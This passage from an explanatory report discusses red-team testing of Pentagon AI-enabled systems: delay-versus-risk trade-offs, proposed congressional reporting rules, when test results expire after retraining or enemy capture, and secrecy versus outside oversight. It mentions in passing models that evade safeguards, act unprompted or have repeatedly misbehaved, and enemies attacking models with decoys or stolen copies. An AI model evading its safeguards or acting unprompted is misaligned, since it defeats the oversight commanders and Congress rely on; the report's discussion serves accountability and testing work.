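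Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers overdue and do not want to restore the old system, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match. In May, it increased the number of approved suppliers of leading models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every two months, evaluators would have 48 models a year to examine, nearly one a week.

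### How much delay is worth it

The two sides are partly arguing about quantities. Suppose a new system would prevent ten casualties a month but has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw. The enemy would exploit the flaw, causing 100 casualties before the army could fix it. One month of testing would find 70 percent of such flaws, and three months would find 90 percent.

| Testing before use | Casualties from delay | Expected casualties from the flaw | Total |
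|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| One month | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Three months | 30 | 2 | 32 |

With these invented figures, a short test is better than a long one or none. If the chance of a flaw were only 5 percent, the army should field the system immediately. In peacetime, when delay causes no deaths, three months of testing would be best. An army can also reduce the trade-off between delay and risk by giving the system to a few units at first while a red team keeps testing it.

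Choosing well therefore requires estimating how likely a hidden flaw is and how much harm it could do, and red-team results are one of the few ways to make that estimate. An organisation that waives the tests also loses the information it would need to judge whether waiving them was wise. The September guidebook describes the hardest case, a system that has already misbehaved several times but could save lives in a coming battle. It does not resolve this case, but it recommends that commanders write down in advance what risks they will accept.

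### Bills before Congress

*U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) describes Congress considering some safeguards while Hegseth pushes for faster adoption of drones and AI. The proposal most relevant to exploitation is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, and the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations.

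| What a company would have to report | When |
|---|---|
| Security incidents such as the theft of a model's parameters | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model | Within seven days of finding that the problem is serious |
| Confirmation that its earlier information is still accurate | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to disclose who has access to their models' parameters and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted. Banks presents the bill as a defence against spies and insiders. Gillibrand is more concerned that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without sensible guardrails.

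The 72-hour rule could be useful to testers because if a thief copies a model, the results of every test that assumed the enemy had no copy become too optimistic, and the Pentagon can't respond unless it is told. But the bill would not require anyone to test a model by attacking it, and its threshold would exclude many smaller companies, such as a start-up that makes recognition software for drones. It was only a proposal in October 2026, and no progress has been reported since. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June addresses similar issues but would offer AI contractors only voluntary guidance on insider threats, followed by an assessment of the risks within a year.

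Other proposals are part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its version of the bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The provision covers who decides to shoot but does not address whether an enemy can mislead that person.

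*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate's version had got through committee. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, was still a bill, but it comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on the wording. Negotiators can drop provisions that only one chamber has approved, so none of these safeguards is binding unless it appears in the act that the president signs.

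### When test results expire

A red team's report on an AI-enabled system can become outdated in a day, whereas a bridge inspector's report stays useful for years because bridges change slowly and nobody is altering the traffic to break them. The following events, among others, could make earlier results for the supply truck unreliable.

| Change | Why earlier results may no longer apply | Sensible first retest |
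|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | It may have lost old weaknesses and gained new ones | Old attacks, ordinary trips and a search for new attacks |
| The army adds a sensor or data feed | The enemy has another way in | Attacks on the new input, alone and in combination |
| The enemy captures a truck | Attackers may now have the model | Attacks designed with full access to it |
| The enemy issues new decoys or jammers | The tests used older ones | Trips against copies of the new equipment |
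| The army moves to a different region | Roads and vehicles differ from those in the tests | Ordinary trips first, then attacks |

Manual 5000.101 covers much of this. The programme manager must set criteria for new tests after fielding, and the test plan must list which measures to check again as the system and the threat change. DOT&E likewise advises programmes to re-evaluate survivability, and possibly effectiveness, when threats, targets or the environment change significantly. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation, so a programme short of money will be tempted to decide that an update is minor, even though nobody can be sure of that without testing it.

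The enemy's changes are harder to track than the developer's, because there is no version number to check. An army may not know that its opponent has taken apart a captured truck. One precaution is to give test results an expiry date, so that a new test is due after, say, six months, even if nobody has noticed a change.

Suppliers can also change a model without telling its users, particularly if it runs on the supplier's computers. NSPM-11 requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can substantially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes it possible to know which version a test result describes, but it doesn't make retesting faster. A nine-month exercise like SABER's would end with results for an obsolete model if the supplier released a new one every three months and the army installed each one.

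Automation can close part of the gap. A computer can replay thousands of old attacks on a new version overnight, and Manual 5000.101 tells testers to automate as much as possible. Searching for new attacks takes longer, so testers might do it only after a major update or news that the enemy has gained access. Test results also stay valid longer for protections that don't depend on the model. For example, a mechanical limit that keeps the truck below 20 km/h will still do so after the software is updated.

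### Secrecy and outside checks

Armed forces have good reason to hide the weaknesses they find. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying another attacker's games, and an enemy could learn just as much from a detailed red-team report. Some weaknesses have no complete fix, so the information may stay dangerous as long as the system is in service.

But secrecy also hides poor testing. If the Pentagon publishes nothing about a drone's resistance to attack, outsiders can't tell whether a red team found no serious weakness, found one that nobody repaired, or never tested the drone. NSPM-11 allows the new test methods themselves to be classified, and calls for publishing them only "where appropriate", so researchers may be unable to check whether the methods are sound.

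Companies also keep secrets, and the September guidebook warns that this secrecy and excessive protection of their property can leave users unsure how a system works. The access rules in Manual 5000.101 help government testers with this problem, but not anyone outside government. The reports required by the Banks–Gillibrand bill would likewise go to the Pentagon.

People with security clearances can do some of the checking. GAO's auditors and congressional committees can examine classified results, and DOT&E exists partly to give Congress a view independent of the services. They all depend on someone having run a demanding test, and DOT&E has lost about half the staff it could use to insist on one.

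The Pentagon could also publish more without helping an enemy. It could state whether an independent red team had attacked a system, how many weeks the team had, whether it had a copy of the model, and when the results expire. These details would not reveal which attacks worked, but they might show an enemy which systems had received the least attention, so the department could publish totals for groups of systems instead. Congress could then at least see how many AI-enabled systems were in use without a current adversarial test.
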